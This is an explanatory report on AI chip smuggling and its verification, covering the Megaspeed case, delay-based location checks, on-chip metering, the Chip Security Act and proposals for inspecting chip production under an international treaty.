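Journalists then found Blackwell hardware in Shanghai. A Chinese company had used an Nvidia GB300 rack as security for a loan, and the bank's filings included the serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had built the rack. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Gigabyte would not say who had bought it. Thomas's *Jensen Huang Said Nvidia's Blackwell Racks Were Too Big to Smuggle* reports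 that the data centre housing the rack has links to Megaspeed and Alice Huang, but that Bloomberg could not establish how the rack got there or whether Megaspeed had diverted it.

Larger claims about Megaspeed need more support. Tom's Hardware mentions a report that Alice Huang arranged the smuggling of 240,000 chips worth $7.5 billion. The customs records to November 2025 show at least 136,000 chips, so even if Megaspeed had diverted all of them, about 100,000 more would have to come from later imports, other companies or shipments missing from the records.

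Nvidia says its own inquiry found no evidence of diversion, that it has always followed the export rules, and that it acts promptly on claims of smuggling. It told the New York Times that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, but C4ADS describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and points to inspections by American and Malaysian officials and by Nvidia. It also says Alice Huang left in August 2025.

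In November 2026 CNN reported that American intelligence had found evidence of an affair between Alice Huang and Jensen Huang, and that officials disagreed over whether Chinese intelligence had recruited her. The attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion. The relationship matters to the inquiry because Nvidia was both Megaspeed's supplier and one of the parties checking where its chips were. Nvidia's board has commissioned an independent investigation, which continued after Jensen Huang resigned and returned as chief executive.

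Congress is examining what Nvidia knew and why the government took so long. In May 2025, Jensen Huang dismissed the idea of smuggling Blackwell systems because they weighed nearly two tons. When House members questioned him for almost 12 hours on 1 December 2026, he mostly answered that he did not know or recall, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). Mast, the House Foreign Affairs chairman, accused him of "willful blindness", according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026). At the Senate hearing two days later, Warren accused him of lying about having counted all of Megaspeed's chips, according to Hendrix.

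These are politicians' accusations, some of them concerning the government, and no court or committee has made a finding. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that his department had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings. Axios reported that President Trump had approved tougher action against suspected smuggling at least three times in 2026 and that Lutnick had repeatedly put it off. The Commerce Department disputed Axios's account of a White House meeting on the subject. The joint statement of 17 November credited the department with the investigation.

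### Why detection takes so long

A chip can pass through several companies before anyone uses it. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but others go through server makers such as Dell and Super Micro. A few large distributors then supply many small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow every chip's paperwork through this network.

American export rules bind foreign resellers, but Nvidia or a server maker is liable for a reseller's conduct only if it knew that the reseller meant to divert the chip. Sellers must investigate warning signs and may not deliberately avoid finding out, but they do not have to track every later owner. To track those owners itself, BIS would need the resellers' records, and usually another government's help to get them.

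BIS's records often end with the first declared customer. Licence applications and export filings show the total a customer has received over the years, but not what is at its data centre today. Most data centres don't have to keep an inventory for BIS, though sites with a special pre-approved status must log their chips and report twice a year. At other sites, inspectors may arrive without a reliable list of the chips that should be there.

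BIS also has few staff abroad to make such visits, so companies do much of the checking. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to state where and how they will use them and to accept inspections. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave these inspections to local salespeople, who have a reason to keep the customer. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of working with the smugglers.

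CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than twice BIS's annual budget of $55 million for enforcing export controls. The agency's whole budget was $191 million in 2025. The administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that would still leave BIS short of resources.

Some of the delay comes after officials begin to suspect a company. They may keep an inquiry secret to avoid warning others in the network, and prosecutors need stronger evidence than a missing chip. The Megaspeed investigation had already begun when American officials saw the unopened boxes in 2024, but they could not tell from the boxes alone where the chips would go.

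CNAS recommends rewards for whistleblowers and a rule requiring companies to notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of owner. If each notice listed serial numbers, investigators who found a rack in Shanghai could identify its last declared owner and know whom to question first, even if smugglers had filed false notices.

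## Can a chip report where it is and what it is doing?

A serial number helps investigators only after they have found the chip. Chips that reported their location could give earlier warning, and recent models already have most of the necessary hardware. A server can time a chip's replies to work out the farthest away it could be, since the chip cannot sense its own position. Finding out what a chip is computing is much harder. Engineers have proposed building meters and licences into the chip, but nobody has yet built either in a form that would withstand an owner determined to cheat.

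### Measuring distance by delay

The location check relies on attestation, a signed statement that a chip makes with a secret key inside it. It has four steps:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from this chip and no other.
4. The landmark converts the time taken into a maximum distance.

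greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a request is sent, the signal has made a round trip of at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the sender. It is probably much closer, because the chip takes time to sign its reply and cables rarely run straight.

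If the landmark is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply rules out China, since even the island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres away, but it does not show whether the chip is in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta. More landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them, but they still cannot identify a building or an owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the method as relatively imprecise. This imprecision matters most near a border. To show that a chip in Hanoi is not in China, a landmark in the city would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays can easily make the reply slower than that.

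An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that added delay makes the range of possible locations suspiciously wide, perhaps the whole globe. Network congestion has the same effect, so a slow reply is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the chip has moved.

Cheating is easier if the regulator allows for slow networks. Suppose honest replies from a site usually take 10 milliseconds but sometimes 30, and the regulator accepts anything up to 30. A smuggler with a fast private line then has 20 milliseconds to spare, enough to hide an extra 2,000 kilometres each way. Microwave links are faster, at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,500 kilometres away.

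The method fails if the owner can copy the chip's key. A smuggler could then send the chip to China and leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to sign the challenges, and every check would pass. Extracting a key from a modern chip is difficult, but researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's protected area for secrets in ordinary processors. An owner might also reinstall an old version of the firmware, the chip's built-in software, that has a known flaw. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that the H100's protection against this is probably too weak, so secure checks may need new chips.

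A chip in a crate cannot respond to a delay check, so these checks miss diversion on the way to a data centre. A registry could still show which chips had never checked in.

The system would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald put firmware development at under $1 million and the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, estimates less than $1 million for setup and several years of maintenance. Both cite the same study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The highest figure is about the price of 400 smuggled chips at $31,000 each.

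Avellar and Grunewald think delay checks could be running in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to four years. A rudimentary version has already worked on H100s.

### Inspections, cameras and return requests

Avellar and Grunewald compare delay checks with five other ways of establishing where chips are:

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
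|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed video cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
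| Delay-based check | Novel | High | Not invasive |

These ratings are the researchers' judgement, not test results. "High" means a method is hard to evade even for a well-resourced buyer linked to a state. That rating seems generous for delay checks, since Avellar and Grunewald themselves list several ways to defeat them.

It may also overstate how well inspections work. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors can guard against dummy servers by checking that the machines work and having a sample of chips sign a cryptographic challenge.

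Inspecting by video costs less than visiting but is easier to fake, because software can now generate a convincing live feed. An auditor directing a walkthrough can ask staff without warning to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Fixed cameras can be placed in view of one another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on another.

BIS would make a random return request by picking serial numbers from a registry and giving the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or consulate. If the owner had diverted a tenth of its chips, 29 requests would give a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one diverted chip. The deadline has to be tight because a courier can fly a diverted chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in a few hours. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore require owners to use an established shipping company, whose records show where a parcel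 started.

Returning chips need not disrupt a data centre much. A study of 1,056 A100s and H100s found that the operator replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year because of faults. Embassies would have more to do, because they would need secure storage and staff who could recognise fake chips. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

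The methods work better together. Delay checks can run all the time at little cost, and a suspicious result can prompt a video check or a visit. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly recommend delay checks backed by a small number of physical inspections.

### A radio inside the chip package

In November 2026 Rajaraman and colleagues, engineers at Texas A&M University, proposed tightening the timing by putting a 5G radio in the same package as the AI chip, so that the chip's replies bypass the owner's server and network. A licensed phone company, not the chip's owner, would run a private 5G cell at each approved site. The cell would pass each challenge to the chip and the chip's reply to the verifier.

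A smuggler could still carry the signals by fibre from a chip in China to an approved cell elsewhere. How long a detour the smuggler can hide depends on how much honest replies vary:

longest hidden detour = fibre speed × (slowest accepted reply − fastest honest reply) ÷ 2

On ordinary 5G, devices have to wait for a turn to transmit, which made the gap about 39 milliseconds, enough to hide almost 4,000 kilometres of fibre. Rajaraman and colleagues cut the gap to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres, by using a faster type of 5G meant for remote surgery and factory controls.

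They then simulated detours of different lengths. Their system rejected 27 per cent of replies when the detour was 150 kilometres, 99 per cent at 250 kilometres, and all of them at 300 kilometres or more. Ordinary 5G rejected every reply only when the detour was at least 2,000 kilometres.

The system also rejects about one honest reply in a thousand. An earlier design by other researchers wiped the chip's key after a single failure, which would have disabled 11 of the 20 honest chips in the simulation. Rajaraman and colleagues instead give the chip a short lease after each successful check. If a check fails, the chip stops computing when its lease runs out and resumes after the next successful check. The verifier flags any chip that fails at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. This rule, applied to the simulated results, flagged every chip with a detour of 100 kilometres or more and no honest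 ones.

These results come from a simulation of one chip, 300 metres from a base station with no other traffic. In a large data centre, thousands of chips would share the same cells. The simulation also didn't include the cross-check with the phone company's records that is supposed to expose a fake base station. The design would not work for the millions of chips already sold, which have no radio.

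### Measuring what a chip does

Knowing that a chip is in Malaysia does not reveal whether it is training a model for a Chinese company. Ansari reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring chips, verifying claims about their use or enforcing rules, and rates how close each is to working:

| Readiness | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, site inspections |
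| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Delay-based location checks, chip registries |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, guarantee processors |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it yet | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval |

Some monitoring needs no change to the chip. A cloud company already records how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and can measure the chips' power use and network traffic. Classifiers using such data have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work.

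The H100 also has performance counters that record its operations, memory use and traffic with other chips. Reading them would be the cheapest form of metering, but engineers designed them to find faults rather than detect cheating. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner, who can access them through the firmware.

A stronger meter would be built into the chip's circuitry. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks each control a piece of the chip's essential logic. The owner obtains a licence, signed with a regulator's key, for a certain amount of computing. The blocks deduct from that amount as the chip works, and when none is left, the chip stops working properly. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

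An H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed, for example, would use up a licence for 2 × 10^21 operations in about a month. A training run of 10^27 operations would need half a million of these licences. A regulator would notice demand on that scale but could not tell from the totals alone whether the chips had been used to train one large model or to answer customers' questions.

A guarantee processor, a separate chip sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, could reveal more by inspecting everything that goes in and out of the AI chip. It could count operations across a cluster without counting any twice, and keep coded fingerprints of the training data so that an inspector could later check a developer's claims. If someone opened the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret data or permanently disable the AI chip.

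The device's designers are confident that some version is feasible but expect strong physical security to take several years. Nobody knows how much the device would slow the AI chip, and a single flaw in it could defeat the whole system. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding location checks to such a device would take less than a year, though a regulator who fully trusted the device might no longer need to know where the chip was.

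Attestation can already show that a chip is genuine and running approved firmware. Proving what a large training run did is harder, because the protected mode has to extend across thousands of chips. The earlier work Ansari relies on found that Nvidia's protected mode did not yet cover several chips working together, though Nvidia planned to add this.

Ansari repeats an earlier estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful. If work began now, metering would become useful between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. It might spread faster, because if the computing power sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the latest two years' sales will make up about 84 per cent of all the computing power ever sold, and the latest four years' sales about 97 per cent. Chips from SMIC would still have no meter unless China agreed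 to add one. Ansari also warns that the work could take about as long as chip manufacturing stays concentrated enough for a few governments to require meters.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring location checks, though not metering, for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Chip Security Act, sponsored in the House by Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster, would direct the Commerce Department to impose this requirement. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

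By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts. The Trump administration had advised lawmakers on the package but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, agreed to include all three in the final version. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both houses still have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it.

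According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill calls for location checks within 180 days, then a study of further security measures. If it became law this month with that deadline unchanged, checks would be due by June 2027. That is sooner than even Avellar and Grunewald's one-year estimate for delay checks, but the bill asks only for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" at the time. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says companies could use periodic site audits instead, for instance at data centres with no internet connection. Eastland reports that the bill requires location tracking or "inventory monitoring". The Commerce Department could therefore adopt anything from cryptographic checks to regular stocktaking, and the law's value would depend heavily on that choice.

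### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia has started tracking its chips without waiting for a law to require it. On 30 November 2026 it announced that AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which reports the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is less than 2 per cent of the 7 million chips from its last two generations that Jensen Huang said Nvidia had sold by October 2025.

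Nvidia's introduction to the service presents it mainly as a way to find faults and idle machines. A small program that the customer installs on each server sends Nvidia data about the chips' condition. At least once a day, the chips also sign a report showing that they are genuine and their firmware is unaltered. This attestation works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the H100 generation, which figures in many of the smuggling cases. The introduction describes no timing checks against landmarks, though Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing them.

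Rajaraman and colleagues object that owners can switch off or remove a program running on their own servers. If the software is compulsory and 1,000 chips suddenly stop reporting, that is a warning, but only if someone follows it up. Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties will be, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia also plans to keep inspecting customers' sites, as it did at Megaspeed.

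### Backdoors, cost and lost sales

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to access or control the chip. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, neither delay checks nor the Chip Security Act requires such features. In a delay check, the chip only has to sign a number, which doesn't let the landmark access the owner's data or stop the chip.

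That answer does not cover every proposal. A chip that stops working when its licence or lease runs out does contain a kill switch, and the bill's second stage calls for a study of further measures. A Chinese buyer could reasonably fear that location checks were a first step. The buyer would also have to trust firmware that an American company writes and can update. Nvidia has published the code of the Fleet Intelligence program, which helps, but customers can't use that code to check what is inside the chip.

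Critics also worry that hackers could exploit a location feature. CAIS Action Fund replies that delay checks would use attestation functions already in the chips and add no new hardware weaknesses. New software can still have bugs, but a program that only signs numbers has little for an attacker to exploit. Remote shutdown is much more dangerous, because an intruder who stole the regulator's key could disable a country's data centres.

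The American chip industry has objected mainly to cost and feasibility. In a letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical review first. Industry representatives had also called tracking untested, but the prototype on H100s and Nvidia's new policy have weakened that complaint. Nobody has yet shown that delay checks work on a large scale against people trying to defeat them. The checks might reduce paperwork for honest owners. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that owners could use location reports as evidence that they had not transferred their chips to someone else.

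According to Transformer, Nvidia's deeper concern is that foreign customers will stop trusting American chips. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, so most of the sales at risk are elsewhere. Supporters of the bill reply that companies would run the checks themselves and notify the government only after confirming a diversion. That should reassure some customers, although Nvidia's own software is meant to support government audits.

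Buyers of large numbers of advanced chips also have few alternatives to Nvidia, because Huawei makes far less. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) quotes an executive at an American server company whose customers in Malaysia now face extra checks. The executive worries that the new American rules could slow business with properly vetted buyers, but says it is too early to tell. The company would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if that helped get orders approved.

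## Could inspectors verify an international limit on chip production?

Export licences and location checks work on chips whose makers must follow US rules. A limit on the world's output of AI chips would also have to bind the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, so China would have to agree to it and let outsiders check compliance. Inspectors could probably verify what declared fabs make, and could confirm with more confidence that a fab had shut down. It would be much harder for them to account for existing chips that their owners do not declare.

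### A draft treaty

The fullest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley, California, that wants governments to halt work on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete treaty text with a commentary on each article.

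The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a level that between 50 and 100 models had passed by mid-2025. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. A council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Each would have a veto, and they could admit other members. A technical body under the council would keep the records and coordinate inspections.

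Under Article VI, the technical body would monitor every plant that makes or could make AI chips, and would track each new chip until it is installed in a declared facility. Any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap yearly world output at a level that lets owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses, but not stockpile.

The draft gives no figure for the cap, but a rough calculation shows how tight it might be. If chips last four years, keeping the world's stock at about 20 million H100-equivalents takes 5 million replacements a year. The computing power sold has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the latest year's sales make up 60 per cent of everything sold so far, or about 12 million H100-equivalents. A cap that allowed only these replacements would cut output by more than half.

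Of the eight proposals for AI treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six would track chip production but only two would cap it. One of those two, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), compares its system to taxation. Production quotas correspond to the tax code, licences to the tax an employer withholds from wages, and supply chain inspections to an audit.

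A cap on the number of chips would achieve little if each new chip could do far more than the last. Article VIII of the draft would therefore ban research into faster or more efficient AI chips and into better ways of making them. In a later paper, Scher suggests enlisting the few companies that dominate chip-design software. Chip designers need this software and a kit of technical data specific to the foundry's process. The software companies and foundries could restrict both to organisations doing permitted work.

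### From the fab to the data centre

Inspectors would start with a short list of plants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. In 2025, most AI chips were made with versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, and Scher and colleagues write that probably only two or three plants could run it.

The next step would be to control what goes into the plants. Under the draft, members could normally sell finished chips to each other, and the technical body would record the sales. Sales of chipmaking tools would need the consent of the whole council. The rule for tools is stricter because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a fab can produce chips for many. Without the stricter rule, a country could join, build up a chip industry with imported tools, and leave.

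Inspectors would also follow deliveries of high-bandwidth memory, which gives them a check on output that does not depend on the fab's yield. For a packaging plant that starts the year with an empty storeroom,

memory stacks delivered = stacks in finished chips + stacks scrapped + stacks in storage

Suppose the plant receives 8 million stacks and reports 900,000 chips with eight stacks each. Those chips contain 7.2 million stacks, so inspectors should find the other 800,000 in storage or among the rejects. If they find only 400,000, the missing stacks are enough for 50,000 unreported chips.

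This check works only for chips that use such memory. Scher and colleagues expected inspectors to recognise AI chips partly by the large amount of this memory they contain, but Huawei's plans for 2026 include 750,000 chips that use a different kind of memory. The draft leaves the definition of an AI chip to an annex, which the members would have to revise as designs changed.

Inside the fab, inspectors would count wafers, good dies and rejects, much as nuclear inspectors account for material at a bulk plant. Earlier arms treaties sometimes avoided such close access. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the perimeter of designated plants for 13 years. They could weigh departing vehicles and x-ray some of them, but could not enter the plants. Chip inspectors would need to go inside because a box of dies is much harder to assess from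 the outside than a lorry large enough to carry a missile.

Inspectors would also have many potential witnesses. In an interview for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), someone with experience of hardware manufacturing said that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design. Such a change needs several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail.

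After chips left the factory, their owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving them, and inspectors could watch the transfer. Members would update their registers of chips every 90 days. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction, so that owners could not pass off working chips as broken. Baker and colleagues propose a lighter version, in which inspectors would trace only a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction and might exempt people who own only a few chips.

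*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades how ready such methods are. A method graded "high" has no technical hurdles left, one graded "medium" would take significant effort to use in the real world, and one graded "low" has no working prototype.

| Task | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Spot new fabs under construction | High |
| Control chipmaking tools and materials | Medium |
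| Inspect working fabs | Medium |
| Track shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Bring chips together in declared data centres | Medium |
| Inspect data centres periodically | High |
| Confirm that a fab has shut down | High |
| Check that new chips contain the required monitoring hardware | Low |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is similarly optimistic about data centres. It rates a registry of chips' owners and locations as highly feasible within a year, along with inspections that count chips by their unique identifiers. It allows up to two years for joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a site. These estimates assume that governments strongly want the system to work. But a production cap depends most on inspecting working fabs, which Barnett and colleagues rate only "medium".

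### Shutting fabs down

A complete halt to chip production is easier to verify than a limit. Barnett and colleagues propose a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips and argue that rival states could check it independently. Advanced fabs are few, large and expensive, and satellite images and electricity readings show whether one is running. Electricity use is a poor guide to a fab's output, but a steep, lasting drop is good evidence that the fab has closed.

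Checking is that easy only when the whole fab closes. Advanced fabs also make processors for phones and ordinary computers, and few governments would give those up to stop AI chips. If a fab stayed open for other products, inspectors would have to go inside to confirm that it wasn't also making AI chips, and verification would be about as difficult as under a cap. Scher and colleagues accepted that a ban on new AI chips would leave fewer chips to divert, but they preferred monitored production because new chips could run existing AI services and other permitted applications.

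The draft has surprisingly loose rules for fabs that close. The technical body would oversee a plant's closure or conversion, and monitoring would end once it was satisfied. That makes sense if the owner has destroyed the tools or sent them away. But a fab that still has its tools could restart, so members would have good reason to keep checking satellite images and electricity use. These checks cost little compared with resident inspectors.

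### Finding undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a limit on computing into three problems:

- Keeping monitored chips compliant.
- Bringing every new chip under monitoring.
- Finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how well inspectors could handle monitored chips, new chips and hidden clusters as the amount of computing that matters shrinks. If inspectors cannot tell what monitored chips are running, they can cut the power. Governments can stop the supply of new chips by halting production at a small number of plants. Neither remedy helps with a hidden cluster, because nobody can switch off chips they have not found. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first on hidden clusters, because smaller sites are harder to detect.

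Researchers have concluded that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The main clue is cooling, because a site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, yet its chips can fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. Smaller sites are harder to spot, since one with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

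Electricity records have a similar limit. A utility will notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines also produce such loads. A group of 100 H100s uses about as much power as an ordinary commercial customer, and there are millions of those.

The 10-megawatt figure rests on one test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. A larger test might change the figure, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. The figure also assumes that owners are not trying to hide their sites. If they are, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

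The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s is about 1/600 the size of the clusters that satellites reliably find. Scher and colleagues' ban begins at runs of 10^24 operations. They calculate how long clusters of various sizes would take to complete such a run, and when the coalition might have registered all the clusters.

| Size in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Target for registration | Can satellites find it? |
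|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Near the limit |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Not reliably |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | No |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | No |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the limit in under two weeks, and satellites might well miss it. The treaty text requires members to register every cluster above 16 H100s within 120 days, but the timetable in the commentary gives the smallest clusters until the second year. To find these clusters, police and inspectors would have to use sales records, interviews with technicians, informants, and payments to owners who hand in their chips.

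The search would also get harder each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three every year. On that trend, a model that takes 100,000 H100s to train today would take about 11,000 in two years, close to the satellite limit, and fewer than 4,000 in three.

This is a strong reason to start monitoring production early. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock cannot grow, and they need to search for it only once, when the treaty begins. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that computing power equivalent to about a million H100s would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. A single owner is very unlikely to have all of it in one place, but if one did, a run of 10^27 operations would take about two weeks. The estimated total is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest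 hidden cluster.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from untracked chips depends on their number, not their share of the total. They are answering the objection that new chips will soon make the old stock irrelevant. Under a production cap, the untracked share would not fall quickly anyway.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues assume that any one check may fail, so they combine six largely independent "layers" of verification:

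- Security features inside AI chips.
- Devices that sample the data passing between chips.
- Sensors that measure power use and other physical signs of activity.
- Programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers.
- Interviews with staff.
- National intelligence work.

In principle, any one of these could verify a whole agreement. The three that rely on equipment still need much research and testing, but governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly soon. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and visits to suspicious sites only as supplements. They rely more on following chips from the factory to detect hidden clusters.

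If the layers really are independent, they add up quickly:

chance of detection = 1 − (chance that the first layer misses × chance that the second misses × …)

Three layers of verification that each had a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation would together have about a 94 per cent chance if they failed independently. But the layers may fail together. For example, a small, carefully vetted military team would be less likely to produce whistleblowers and less likely to reveal anything in interviews. A government that wanted to cheat would also choose the kind of violation it was least likely to be caught in. If inspectors had a 94 per cent chance of catching misuse of declared chips but a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster, they would have only about a 30 per cent chance of catching that government.

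Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative propose a similar mixture in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, both proposals include chip registries, production tracking, on-site inspectors, cameras, satellites, whistleblowers, and checks inside and outside the chip. Harack and colleagues add fab inspections and official approval before training starts, while Baker and colleagues add rerunning declared computations and using signals intelligence. Of these differences, fab inspections matter most for a production limit, because records that begin with a finished chip cannot show whether the fab made others.

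### Trade secrets and military sites

Inspectors who counted dies would learn the fab's yield, which chipmakers keep secret. The draft treaty requires the technical body to protect commercial secrets, but also to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. TSMC's yields would therefore reach the Chinese government, which wants SMIC to catch up with TSMC.

A compromise might borrow from Baker and colleagues' plans for AI models, which companies guard at least as closely. Both sides would examine and secure a computer that takes in confidential data but releases only a short result, such as whether a test was passed. A similar computer could perhaps check a fab's books and report only whether they balanced. Inspectors would still have to verify the figures the fab entered.

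The same difficulty is greater at military sites. A limit of 16 H100s could cover the computing centres of armed forces and intelligence agencies, including some that do no AI work. For sensitive sites, the draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that other members may see this as unfair. There is some precedent for openness, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1991 to exchange the locations of their declared strategic weapons, although they did not have to reveal what their military computers were doing.

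If a member suspected a secret site, it could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and would have to accept up to 20 such visits a year. But the whole council has to approve each visit, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own soil. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1990s treaty, gives the inspected country no right to refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever requested a challenge inspection under it. The American and Chinese governments would probably rely more on their own satellites and spies, which the draft explicitly permits.

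### Inspecting Taiwan

Because China claims Taiwan as its own territory, Taiwan could not easily join the treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear safeguards. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants under an agreement that also includes the United States. Taiwan could make a similar arrangement for its fabs.

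That would settle the legal form but not who would do the inspecting. If Chinese officials took part, Taiwan would have to admit them to its most valuable factories. If they did not, Beijing would have to trust others to count the chips made in Taiwan, the world's largest source of AI chips. Both sides might accept inspectors from other countries, but the treaty would then need a different rule about sharing what the inspectors learned.

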